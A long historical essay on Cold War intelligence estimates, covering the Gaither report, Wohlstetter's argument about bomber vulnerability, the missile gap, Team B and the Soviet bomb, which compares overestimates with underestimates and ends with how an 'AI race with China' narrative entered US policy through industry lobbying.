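Panel members briefed Eisenhower on 4 November 1957, a month after Sputnik. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower answers that American forces were probably stronger than the panel had suggested. He said overseas bases spread the bombers out and threatened the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main weapon for another five years, thought the truly critical period would come after that, and disliked "government by crisis". The week before, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he had remarked that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets got from a first test to "a true operational capability". Few people who later argued publicly about the missile gap distinguished between a first test and an operational capability.

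Three days later the panel presented its report to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, attacked the shelter programme. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records his argument that if Americans built shelters and their European allies could not, the United States could write those allies off. He also pointed out that the Soviets had made their greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than ever before in peacetime. Eisenhower said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of what it did to the people, but that he could not.

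Sprague saved his best evidence for a smaller meeting in the president's office afterwards. He reported that on a recent day when SAC was not on alert, relatively few of its planes could have taken off before an attack arrived. SAC had improved since then, but not enough. This information came from SAC's own headquarters and did not depend on guesses about Soviet production.

Whether Robert Sprague's worry was justified depended partly on who would attack first. In American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), he recalled a commander who did not share it because he expected to see Soviet planes massing and meant to destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, the commander replied that it was his policy.

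Eisenhower ended the council meeting by wondering aloud how long its business would stay secret. By 26 November, less than three weeks later, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences* had reported that the White House had "belatedly confirmed" the panel's existence. On 20 December the Washington Post published an account of the findings, which Senator Joseph Clark told the Senate was accurate. Halperin concludes that the leaks apparently came from both the administration and the panel. Some members campaigned publicly for their proposals, though Gaither did not.

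The Gaither report was about surviving a Soviet attack, but because its text stayed secret after its contents leaked, it was mistaken for a plan for an American attack. The columnist Arthur Krock guessed that the panel had recommended striking first, then corrected himself two days later. In March 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, nevertheless complained to Eisenhower that American commentators were discussing "preventive war" as a proposal of the Gaither committee.

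### Wohlstetter's argument about bombers

RAND did much of its work for the Air Force. Its *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 measures to give SAC more warning, get more aircraft away and help it recover from an attack. The title page carries an Air Force contract number, and RAND let only authorised people read it. A contractor in this position has more reason to find a large threat, which helps its client's budget, than to find that its client's bombers are vulnerable to attack. Such a finding might have to come from outside because, Halperin suggests, serving military chiefs felt unable to admit serious weakness even while asking for money.

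Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist most closely associated with the argument, had been working on it for years. A study by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared ways of basing the bomber force for 1956 to 1961, from overseas operating bases to flights from the United States with refuelling in the air. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) then warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the bombers would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviets might be able to build one by the end of the 1950s. They wrote this three years before Sputnik and before the agencies forecast 500 Soviet missiles, so the argument cannot have started from that forecast. According to Halperin, a secret RAND report prepared under Wohlstetter heavily influenced the Gaither panel's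 proposals on bombers, and his colleague Herman Kahn's ideas influenced those on shelters.

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public late in 1958, when most commentators assumed that neither side would dare to attack once both had nuclear weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence "is not automatic", because it depends on the damage the victim could still do after an attack. To strike second, a force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's defences and destroy its targets.

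Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country owns 1,000 bombers but can get only 200 into the air before an attack arrives. If 90 per cent of those receive the order, 80 per cent of those that receive it reach enemy territory, half of these get past the defences and 80 per cent of the survivors destroy their targets, about 58 bombers succeed. Buying another 1,000 bombers for the same runways would add nothing, because still only 200 could take off in time. Getting 400 into the air in time would double the number that succeed. Wohlstetter therefore thought it a mistake to treat the technological race as a matter of matching the other side's weapons.

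Wohlstetter's argument still depended on the size of the attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with 10,000 missiles the Soviets would be mad to attack a country that had ten bombers with hydrogen bombs. Assuming each bomber was in a strong shelter at its own base, Wohlstetter put its chance of surviving at about one in a million. With 1,000 warheads aimed at each base, that is the result even if each warhead has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the bomber, because 0.986 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly one in a million. If only ten such warheads were aimed at each base, the bomber would survive about 87 times in 100.

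The Soviet Union had about four ICBM launchers in 1961, and SAC had dozens of bases, so the disarming missile attack that the Gaither panel and RAND most feared was impossible at that time. Other parts of the argument did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. Bombers that cannot take off in time are vulnerable to aircraft as well as missiles, and Sprague worried about Soviet bombers on one-way missions. The distinction between striking first and striking second also remained valid, and it mattered more once the Soviets deployed missiles in large numbers.

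Wohlstetter's judgment that deterrence might fail at some point in the 1960s falls somewhere in between. He argued that the Soviets could afford to fire a thousand missiles or more, a claim about capability. He rightly mocked Western writers for assuming that the Soviets would attack in whatever way was easiest to detect. But he asked what a "reasonable Russian planning war" would do, and gave much less attention to whether the Russians were planning one. At the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that Russian documents opened since Wohlstetter wrote show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States.

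Others soon used the argument for their own purposes. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's commentary on Wohlstetter's article, argues that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had written that the United States needed to do more, but he had also warned against confusing deterrence with a larger arsenal.

### Ellsberg's account of RAND

Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, as a young economist. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) quotes his memoir at length. Ellsberg remembered that nearly every department was obsessed with one problem, how to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks that summer, reading secret studies late into the night. He and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect.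 The analysts believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress "or even the President". After dinner parties, the men stayed at the table to talk secrets while their wives, who had no security clearances, went to another room.

People at RAND argued fiercely, regardless of rank. When Ellsberg, the most junior person at his first meeting, ventured an opinion, Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted and decided he had found a home. But in his account, these arguments were about how to stop a Soviet attack, and everyone started from the same secret estimates. When he learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, he wrote, the news "virtually demolished" the premise that they were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The debates at RAND had not exposed the weakness of that premise, and secrecy kept out most of the people who might have challenged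 it.

Ellsberg published the memoir in 2017, after decades as an opponent of nuclear weapons. It is good evidence of what he believed and how the work felt, especially because he was describing his own mistake. It is much weaker evidence for numbers and dates, as his recollection of the 1961 estimate shows. It also cannot prove that RAND's culture caused the error. Fred Kaplan recalled at the JFK Library discussion that almost everyone in American intelligence thought the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first, and most of those people had never worked at RAND. Belfield also chose his quotations from the memoir to show a resemblance to people who work on AI risk, so they may make RAND sound more like a movement than the whole book does.

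Decades later, Sprague told WGBH that the chiefs of all four services stood along the wall during his briefing in the president's office, and that nobody asked a question. He correctly recalled what he had told the president, but he got both of these details wrong, in ways that made the scene more dramatic. The official list from 1957 includes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Air Force, but no chief from the Army, Navy or Marines, and the note-taker recorded that Sprague answered a question from Secretary Dulles.

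### From newspaper columns to Kennedy's campaigns

Journalists were writing about a missile race before the Gaither panel existed. In his mid-1950s column *The Race We Must Win*, Stewart Alsop, citing people "who should know", gave the United States about an even chance of getting an ICBM into the air before the Soviet Union. In August 1957 he was the first to report that Gaither was studying defences against atomic attack, and he worried that nothing solid would come of the study in a "mood of complacency".

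Joseph Alsop, who for years had shared a column with his brother Stewart, became the better-known voice on the missile gap. In 1958 Wohlstetter criticised him for complacency. Alsop had called the attacker's problem "astronomically difficult" because the Soviets would have to hit at least 400 SAC bases almost at once. Wohlstetter replied that this was more than ten times the real number. By January 1960 Alsop was attacking the Eisenhower administration for gambling on low estimates. A columnist without access to secret figures could be badly wrong in either direction, and his readers could not tell.

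John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. It suited his larger theme that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. He said the United States was losing "the satellite missile race" and blamed "penny-pinching budget cutbacks", among other things. He also made an argument that did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. He wanted to avoid "conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", and said that if the country had to err, it should "err on the side of security".

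That is a better argument than any particular forecast because it allows for the forecast being wrong. Its weakness is that it assumes building too many missiles is safer than building too few, which may not be true in a security dilemma. It is also hard to disprove, since no photograph can show that a country has enough missiles.

As president, Kennedy secretly taped a conversation in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" of the missile gap on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it. He also suggested that the Eisenhower administration had contributed, and asked for somebody to look into the history.

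### Did the advisers cause the missile build-up?

Belfield argues that experts at RAND and elsewhere persuaded the United States to sprint for ICBMs, and that this plausibly brought the missiles' development and stockpiling forward by about five years. The dates do not fit the claim about development. Eisenhower told the Gaither panel that work on ballistic missiles had really begun in 1954 and 1955, when a light enough warhead began to look feasible. The panel itself proposed larger numbers of missiles that were already named and scheduled: Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter and the submarine-launched Polaris. Belfield's own chronology includes a failed American test in June 1957, five months before the panel reported, and a first success in November 1958, so the panel's advice can hardly have created the missile.

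Advisers before the Gaither committee have a better claim to have influenced the American missile programme. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that the National Security Council give the Air Force's ICBM the highest national priority, which helped to speed up the programme before anyone spoke of a missile gap.

The Gaither report had a modest effect on Eisenhower's spending. On 11 November 1957, according to Goodpaster's notes, Eisenhower was thinking of a defence budget of about $39.5 billion. That was $1.5 billion more than the $38 billion officials had settled on earlier, but he had told the panel that prices had since risen 6 per cent, so keeping pace with them would have taken about $40.3 billion. A year later Wohlstetter complained that the shock of Sputnik had produced only a "small increment" in spending. According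 to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Eisenhower approved modest increases, sped up work on reconnaissance satellites and opposed crash programmes unless scientific analysis showed real promise. He also took an interest in getting bombers off the ground faster, but SAC had devised its alert plan before the panel endorsed it. In their official history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2000) likewise conclude that the administration dealt with the supposed gap "without resorting to massive expenditures".

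The larger build-up came under Kennedy. He asked for more Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles in the first months of 1961, before the September estimate showed that there was no missile gap. That October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech that Ellsberg had helped to shape. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, far above the 600 that the Gaither panel had wanted for an initial force.

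The government did not cut its missile plans once the fear of being behind proved baseless, which suggests that fear was not the only reason for them. Wohlstetter's argument may partly explain why: missiles in submarines or hardened silos were harder to destroy than parked bombers, and so worth having even against a small Soviet force. In its 1976 foreword, the Joint Committee on Defense Production credited the Gaither report with a "major shift in strategic thinking", because it overturned the belief that the nuclear balance would stay stable on its own. The advisers therefore bear some responsibility for the kind of force the United States built, though their influence does not explain why the country needed a thousand missiles rather than three hundred.

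Kaplan and McNamara put more weight on the armed services, and Kaplan especially on the Air Force's interest in high estimates. Naftali emphasises Soviet behaviour. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin as though he were ahead, and a president could not easily assume that he was bluffing. The agencies also still expected the Soviet force to grow, which it did.

Halperin, writing in 1961, doubted that the panel's ideas were new, since the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council had discussed most of them before. He compared its report with NSC 68, a 1950 government paper that called for a large rise in defence spending. Truman initialled that paper only after the Korean War had begun, and it then became the justification for the increase. On this view, advisers provide a plan, but carrying it out takes a crisis and a willing president. Sputnik was the crisis in 1957,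 and Congress pressed for more spending, but Eisenhower was not willing.

The same experts backed all of the panel's proposals, so comparing what happened to each gives a rough test of the advisers' influence. Kennedy got the money for missiles, which the Air Force and the Navy supported, but failed to get large sums out of Congress for fallout shelters, which no armed service fought for. That suggests the services mattered more than the advisers. But the Joint Chiefs also wanted the Nike-Zeus anti-missile system, and McNamara, two of Eisenhower's defence secretaries and most of the government's scientists opposed deploying it. It remained in research and development, so in that case scientific advice helped to hold back a weapon the military wanted.

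## Overestimates and underestimates compared

The missile gap was a very large mistake, but one case cannot show whether governments usually overestimate their rivals. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, compared it with the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. He argued that both times, well-meaning experts persuaded the United States to sprint against a rival that was not sprinting. He worries that AI researchers will do the same if they come to believe China has even a modest chance of reaching AGI first.

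### The German bomb and the man who left

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and many of the physicists who had fled to America expected Hitler to exploit the discovery. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about it in August 1939. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. When Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, his armaments minister and German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. German industry also needed the labour and materials for other weapons.

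The CIA historian Donald Steury disagrees with Belfield. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), he remarks in passing that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. Belfield's account is more credible, because the Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had built one by December 1942.

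Belfield thinks the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He has good evidence that the campaign mattered. For two years after Einstein's letter, the United States did very little, until a scientist arrived from Britain and pressed his American colleagues to act. No other country in the war spent nearly as much on a bomb. But the figure of a decade is a guess. The Soviet bomb of 1949 cannot show how long a country would have needed without the Manhattan Project, because Soviet spies had stolen secrets from it.

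Some commenters objected that Belfield was relying on hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and if the fears had been correct, holding back might have left a murderous regime with the world's only nuclear weapons. Belfield had already conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay makes the same concession. But he maintained the narrower claim that accurate information would have been very valuable at the time, and that the work continued anyway when such information arrived, in 1944 about Germany and in 1961 about Soviet missiles.

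Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign over the news that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He had been uneasy since March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*. He heard the news towards the end of the year and asked to go home.

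Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason the others stayed was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work. One of Belfield's readers pointed out that Rotblat's colleagues had access to the same information about Germany as he did. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why they carried on. By 1944 the project had acquired other purposes, and the people working on it had become attached to it.

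Secrecy prevented Rotblat from making his case. The security chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

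Another reader raised the more damaging objection that Belfield had built his essay on two overestimates and mentioned underestimates only briefly, without letting them affect his conclusions. Belfield agreed that two cases chosen for their outcomes could not establish a pattern. He had wanted to give future advisers a memorable story that would make them check whether they were really in a race. That is a reasonable aim, but a story about an underestimate might make the same advisers hurry.

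### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. Belfield says that the Americans expected it to take a decade, but the CIA's forecasts were better than that. In October 1946 its Office of Reports and Estimates expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The analysts' later forecasts were more precise but less accurate. A July 1948 memorandum, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they gave the mid-1953 date again in September, after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

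Steury shows how the analysts worked out one of their dates. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, 31 months before they tested a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked: they knew for certain that a bomb would work, they had captured German specialists, and they had spies inside the Manhattan Project, though the CIA did not believe the spying had helped.

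The analysts thought even January 1950 was optimistic because the Soviet Union seemed to have too little uranium. Better evidence came from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where an informant reported in early 1947 that a chemical plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Such large amounts of calcium that pure could only be for making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make perhaps 60 tons of the metal. The analysts knew this but trusted their figures for uranium reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. By then the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

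Analysts erred in both directions by judging the Soviet Union by American experience. They expected the Soviets to mass-produce missiles because American industry could have done so, and to take as long to build a bomb as the Americans had. The mistake about the bomb is harder to excuse because in that case the analysts had direct evidence and rejected it. The same office was right about Soviet intentions, consistently advising that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Steury thinks this advice helped to restrain Western governments.

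The underestimate produced restraint only briefly. A government that finds it has been complacent may well overreact, and Burr describes the discovery of the Soviet test as one of the stimuli for NSC 68, which called for much higher defence spending.

### Wohlstetter's argument for underestimation

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had warned of a Soviet surprise attack, argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that underestimating the Soviets had become a habit. He compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with the missile forces the Soviet Union later deployed and found that the forecasts had been too low for years. This finding was awkward for critics of the arms race, who had often blamed it on American exaggeration.

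Senator Malcolm Wallop later made the same complaint in his separate views in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). He wrote that the agencies first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles. When the Soviets had nearly matched it, he wrote, the agencies thought they were unlikely to go much further, but they did. The missile totals support him. The United States stopped at roughly 1,000 ICBMs. Archival figures in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) put the Soviet total at about 1,250 in 1970, not counting the oldest types.

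Wohlstetter's comparison has three limitations. It begins just after the agencies had corrected their missile gap estimates, so it leaves out their worst overestimates. Forecasts made in successive years are also not independent. If analysts assume for eight years that a rival will stop at 1,000 missiles, they have made one mistake, but it appears as eight in a table. Finally, missile numbers are only one measure of a force, and by 1974 the agencies were overestimating warheads. They projected 7,000 to 14,000 on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500.

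Wohlstetter also objected to the phrase "arms race". Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the phrase misled as much as it informed. But he did not think the public was unreasonable to believe in a race, since each country was following the other's weapons programmes with almost desperate attention.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the charge of underestimation had reached the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to let outsiders reassess the CIA's evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two outside panels studied technical questions, and a third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. The "A team" was the group of government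 analysts writing that year's estimate.

The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives, which had twelve weeks at most. Its report, CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), states that the organisers chose members known to take "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The members included Daniel Graham, a retired general, Thomas Wolfe of RAND and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official. At the first meeting, recorded in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes said he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, who had also helped write the Gaither report. Nitze joined as an adviser.

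The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the technical panels and the government analysts had learned from each other. It was much more critical of the panel on objectives, whose membership was "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The CIA had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to get a bleaker estimate.

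Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, it made sense to ask people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he suggested, might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good answer to the complaint that the members were one-sided, but a panel of critics can show only that the evidence allows another interpretation. Somebody still has to decide which interpretation is better, and the committee declined to try. Wallop reasonably objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true.

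Team B mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It argued that the agencies relied too heavily on photographs and intercepted signals and neglected what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. It said that because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, they assumed the Soviets wanted nuclear weapons only for deterrence. Team B concluded that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. Its predictions about particular weapons are easier to check.

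Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half of its warheads land. In 1974 the agencies put this radius at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles. After Team B challenged them, the agencies generally assumed about 400. Soviet documents in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet leadership on defence industry, give 650 to 700 metres, so the agencies had already overestimated Soviet accuracy and the revision increased their error.

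For the next set of missiles, which the Soviets began testing in 1977, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres, but the true figure was 350 to 430. Podvig attributes this mainly to a confusion over timing, for which Team B was not responsible. The agencies seem to have mistaken upgraded missiles for a new generation they had expected in the 1980s.

Differences of this size greatly affect the outcome of an attack on missile silos. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres (an invented figure). The chance that one warhead succeeds is 1 − 0.5^((300/r)²), where r is the radius just described. If r is 250 metres, the chance is 63 per cent, and two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 140 intact. If r is 400 metres, the chance falls to 32 per cent and about 460 silos survive. In 1981 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent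 of American silos with two warheads each. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991, long after the peak that Team B had feared.

The agencies mostly expected the Soviets to use the Backfire bomber against Europe and China. Team B replied that the bomber could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air, but admitted that the Soviets had few tankers and had practised refuelling very little. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 and cited photographs of a growing factory as a sign that there might be more. The usual figure for 1984 is about 235 in service. Factory floor space had also misled bomber analysts in the 1950s.

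**Submarine detection.** In 1975 the agencies gave the Soviets little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B knew that the Soviets were spending heavily on unusual methods of detection, such as looking for a submarine's wake, and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that they might already have deployed one. No such system came to light. Team B could reasonably say that a breakthrough was possible, but it treated the lack of evidence as a hint of hidden success, which made its suspicion almost impossible to disprove.

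Team B was partly right about the SS-16 missile. The agencies expected the Soviets to deploy only a small number, probably in silos, and to give up the mobile version if the two countries signed a second arms control treaty. Team B thought the programme would continue and that the Soviets would secretly stockpile parts for converting a shorter-range missile into an SS-16. Soviet documents confirm that the Soviets planned in the mid-1970s for about 260 mobile missiles. But the military was dissatisfied with the SS-16, and the Soviet government agreed in the treaty negotiations to eliminate it.

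Team B also pointed out that American intelligence had underestimated Soviet military spending by half. This was true, and the agencies had just corrected the error. But if analysts had already counted the missiles by satellite, doubling the spending estimate mostly meant that each missile had cost more than the Americans thought.

### Was Team B right about Soviet aims?

Team B's defenders say that it was right about what mattered most. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) argued that American scientists had assumed there was only one rational view of nuclear weapons and had believed Soviet colleagues who told them what they wanted to hear. Soviet officers writing for each other discussed how to win a nuclear war and largely ignored the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Soviet Union also kept building weapons after it drew level with the United States in about 1969. In a 2025 introduction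 to a reprint of the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), a think tank found some of the same faults in current American assessments.

Team B was probably right that the agencies knew too little about Soviet military thought, and the Senate committee agreed that the agencies' treatment of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. But officers' writings are weaker evidence of what a government will do than of how its military thinks, because every army studies how to win, even if its government hopes never to fight.

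Podvig found nothing in the Soviet documents to suggest that a first strike was an objective. In the late 1960s Soviet leaders argued over whether to keep vulnerable missiles, useful mainly for striking first, or pay for stronger silos that could survive an attack, and they chose the silos. Team B had interpreted hardened bunkers and civil defence as preparations for winning a war, but a country that wants to survive an attack and retaliate needs them too. Accuracy is a better test, because only a country planning to destroy the other side's missiles needs high accuracy. In the late 1970s the Soviets were developing a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, but did not deploy it.

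Podvig thinks the Soviet programme kept growing mainly because nobody in the Soviet system could restrain the weapons industry, and he does not describe the programme as harmless. His explanation supports Team B on one point, since Team B had rejected the idea that Soviet programmes were chiefly a response to American ones.

The press reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee called this report incorrect. Still, by early 1978 the agencies were writing that the Soviets aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war", and Podvig believes Team B influenced the agencies. Fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviets could destroy most American land-based missiles, then helped justify the MX and Trident II missiles. A presidential commission dismissed the fear in 1983 but recommended deploying the MX.

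### Missile threats after the Cold War and a Soviet mistake

In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, concluded that several states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. In the Arms Control Association article, Thielmann cites this as an example of worst-case analysis continuing after the Cold War. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan weeks after the report, which seemed to vindicate the commission, but it did not flight-test an ICBM until July 2017, 19 years later. In 1999 the intelligence agencies, which were less alarmed than the commission, wrote that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the following decade. Iran launched a satellite in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2010.

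The commission could defend its forecast on the grounds that the five years ran from the moment a government decided to build an ICBM, and it had warned that the United States might not notice the decision. North Korea may have decided late, or it may have tried and failed for years. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but nobody can say whether it was wrong without knowing when the decision was made. Newspaper readers who saw "five years" were unlikely to appreciate this condition.

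The Soviet Union apparently also made a mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. According to Belfield, the Soviets believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, which both countries signed in 1972. The Soviets violated the treaty themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield describes their belief as only part of the reason. In a reply to a reader, he adds that the programme already had powerful supporters who stood to gain from its growth. Those supporters may have found the American threat convincing because it suited their interests.

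### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of the estimate | Error | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–44 | Physicists in the United States | Too high | No German crash programme | Manhattan Project, which continued after the fear had gone |
| First Soviet bomb, 1946–49 | CIA analysts | Too low | Most probable date almost four years late | Surprise; one stimulus for NSC 68 |
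| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Intelligence agencies; advisers and politicians spread it | Too high | At least 35 times for mid-1961 | Support for a build-up that outlasted the error |
| Soviet ICBM numbers, 1960s | US officials and agencies | Too low | Soviets passed the US total by about 250 | Distrust of the agencies; Team B |
| Soviet missile accuracy, late 1970s | Intelligence agencies | Too high | 220–280 metres against 350–430 | "Window of vulnerability"; support for new missiles |
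| Backfire bomber, 1976 | Team B | Too high | 500 against about 235 | No separate effect established |
| New ICBM states, 1998 | Rumsfeld Commission | Apparently too high | 5 years against 19 for North Korea | Support for missile defence |
| US biological weapons, 1970s | Soviet government | Too high | No US programme to match | Part of the reason for a vast secret programme |

Six of the eight errors are overestimates, but this does not mean that three-quarters of such claims are too high. Calculating a base rate would require a list of all the estimates that governments received about their rivals, or a fair sample of them, and nobody has compiled one. This report includes these cases because people argued about them afterwards, and accurate estimates attract less attention. Belfield suggests, for example, that assessments of rivals in the battleship race of the early 1900s may have been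 accurate.

The cases also influenced one another. Analysts who had exaggerated the missile gap had reason to be cautious in the 1960s, and Team B based its argument on the low forecasts of that decade. The number of rows in the table is also a matter of choice, since Team B could have one row or five, and each annual forecast of Soviet missiles could have its own. Some warnings also affect the outcome they predict. The SS-16 never became the threat that Team B described, partly because American negotiators got the Soviets to give it up.

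## How the AI race with China entered US policy

Podvig could check Team B's claims against Soviet documents. Comparable Chinese documents on AI are not public, but the Americans who announced a race with China left a long record of reports, testimony, advertisements and job changes. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race to promote the policies it wanted. Liu also wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study.

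Liu's article covers testimony to Congress, commission reports, company submissions, lobbying campaigns, defence contracts, appointments and political donations from 2017 to 2026. It sets out who claimed there was a race, what they asked for and what they stood to gain. The article found that companies and their allies invoked China in support of export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It also argues that the story of a race to lasting dominance misreads Chinese policy and could be self-fulfilling.

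Such a trail shows who said what and when, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because an official may cite a report to defend a decision already made. A search for uses of the race claim also misses the times officials heard it and ignored it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the race narrative "a fiction" before the study appeared. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also funded CSET and RAND, two think tanks in the story. The article criticizes the policies they supported, so the shared funder does not seem to have softened it.

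### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which they placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race. The plan was good evidence that the Chinese government wanted to lead in AI, but weaker evidence that China was able to.

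Companies soon began using the comparison in Congress. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That figure depends heavily on whether it includes private investment, in which American companies are far ahead. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had observed in 2019 that technology companies and the defence establishment were mainly the ones announcing an arms race most loudly.

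Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners. Besides Eric Schmidt, they include Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI figures from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold computing services to the government, and the commission recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers.

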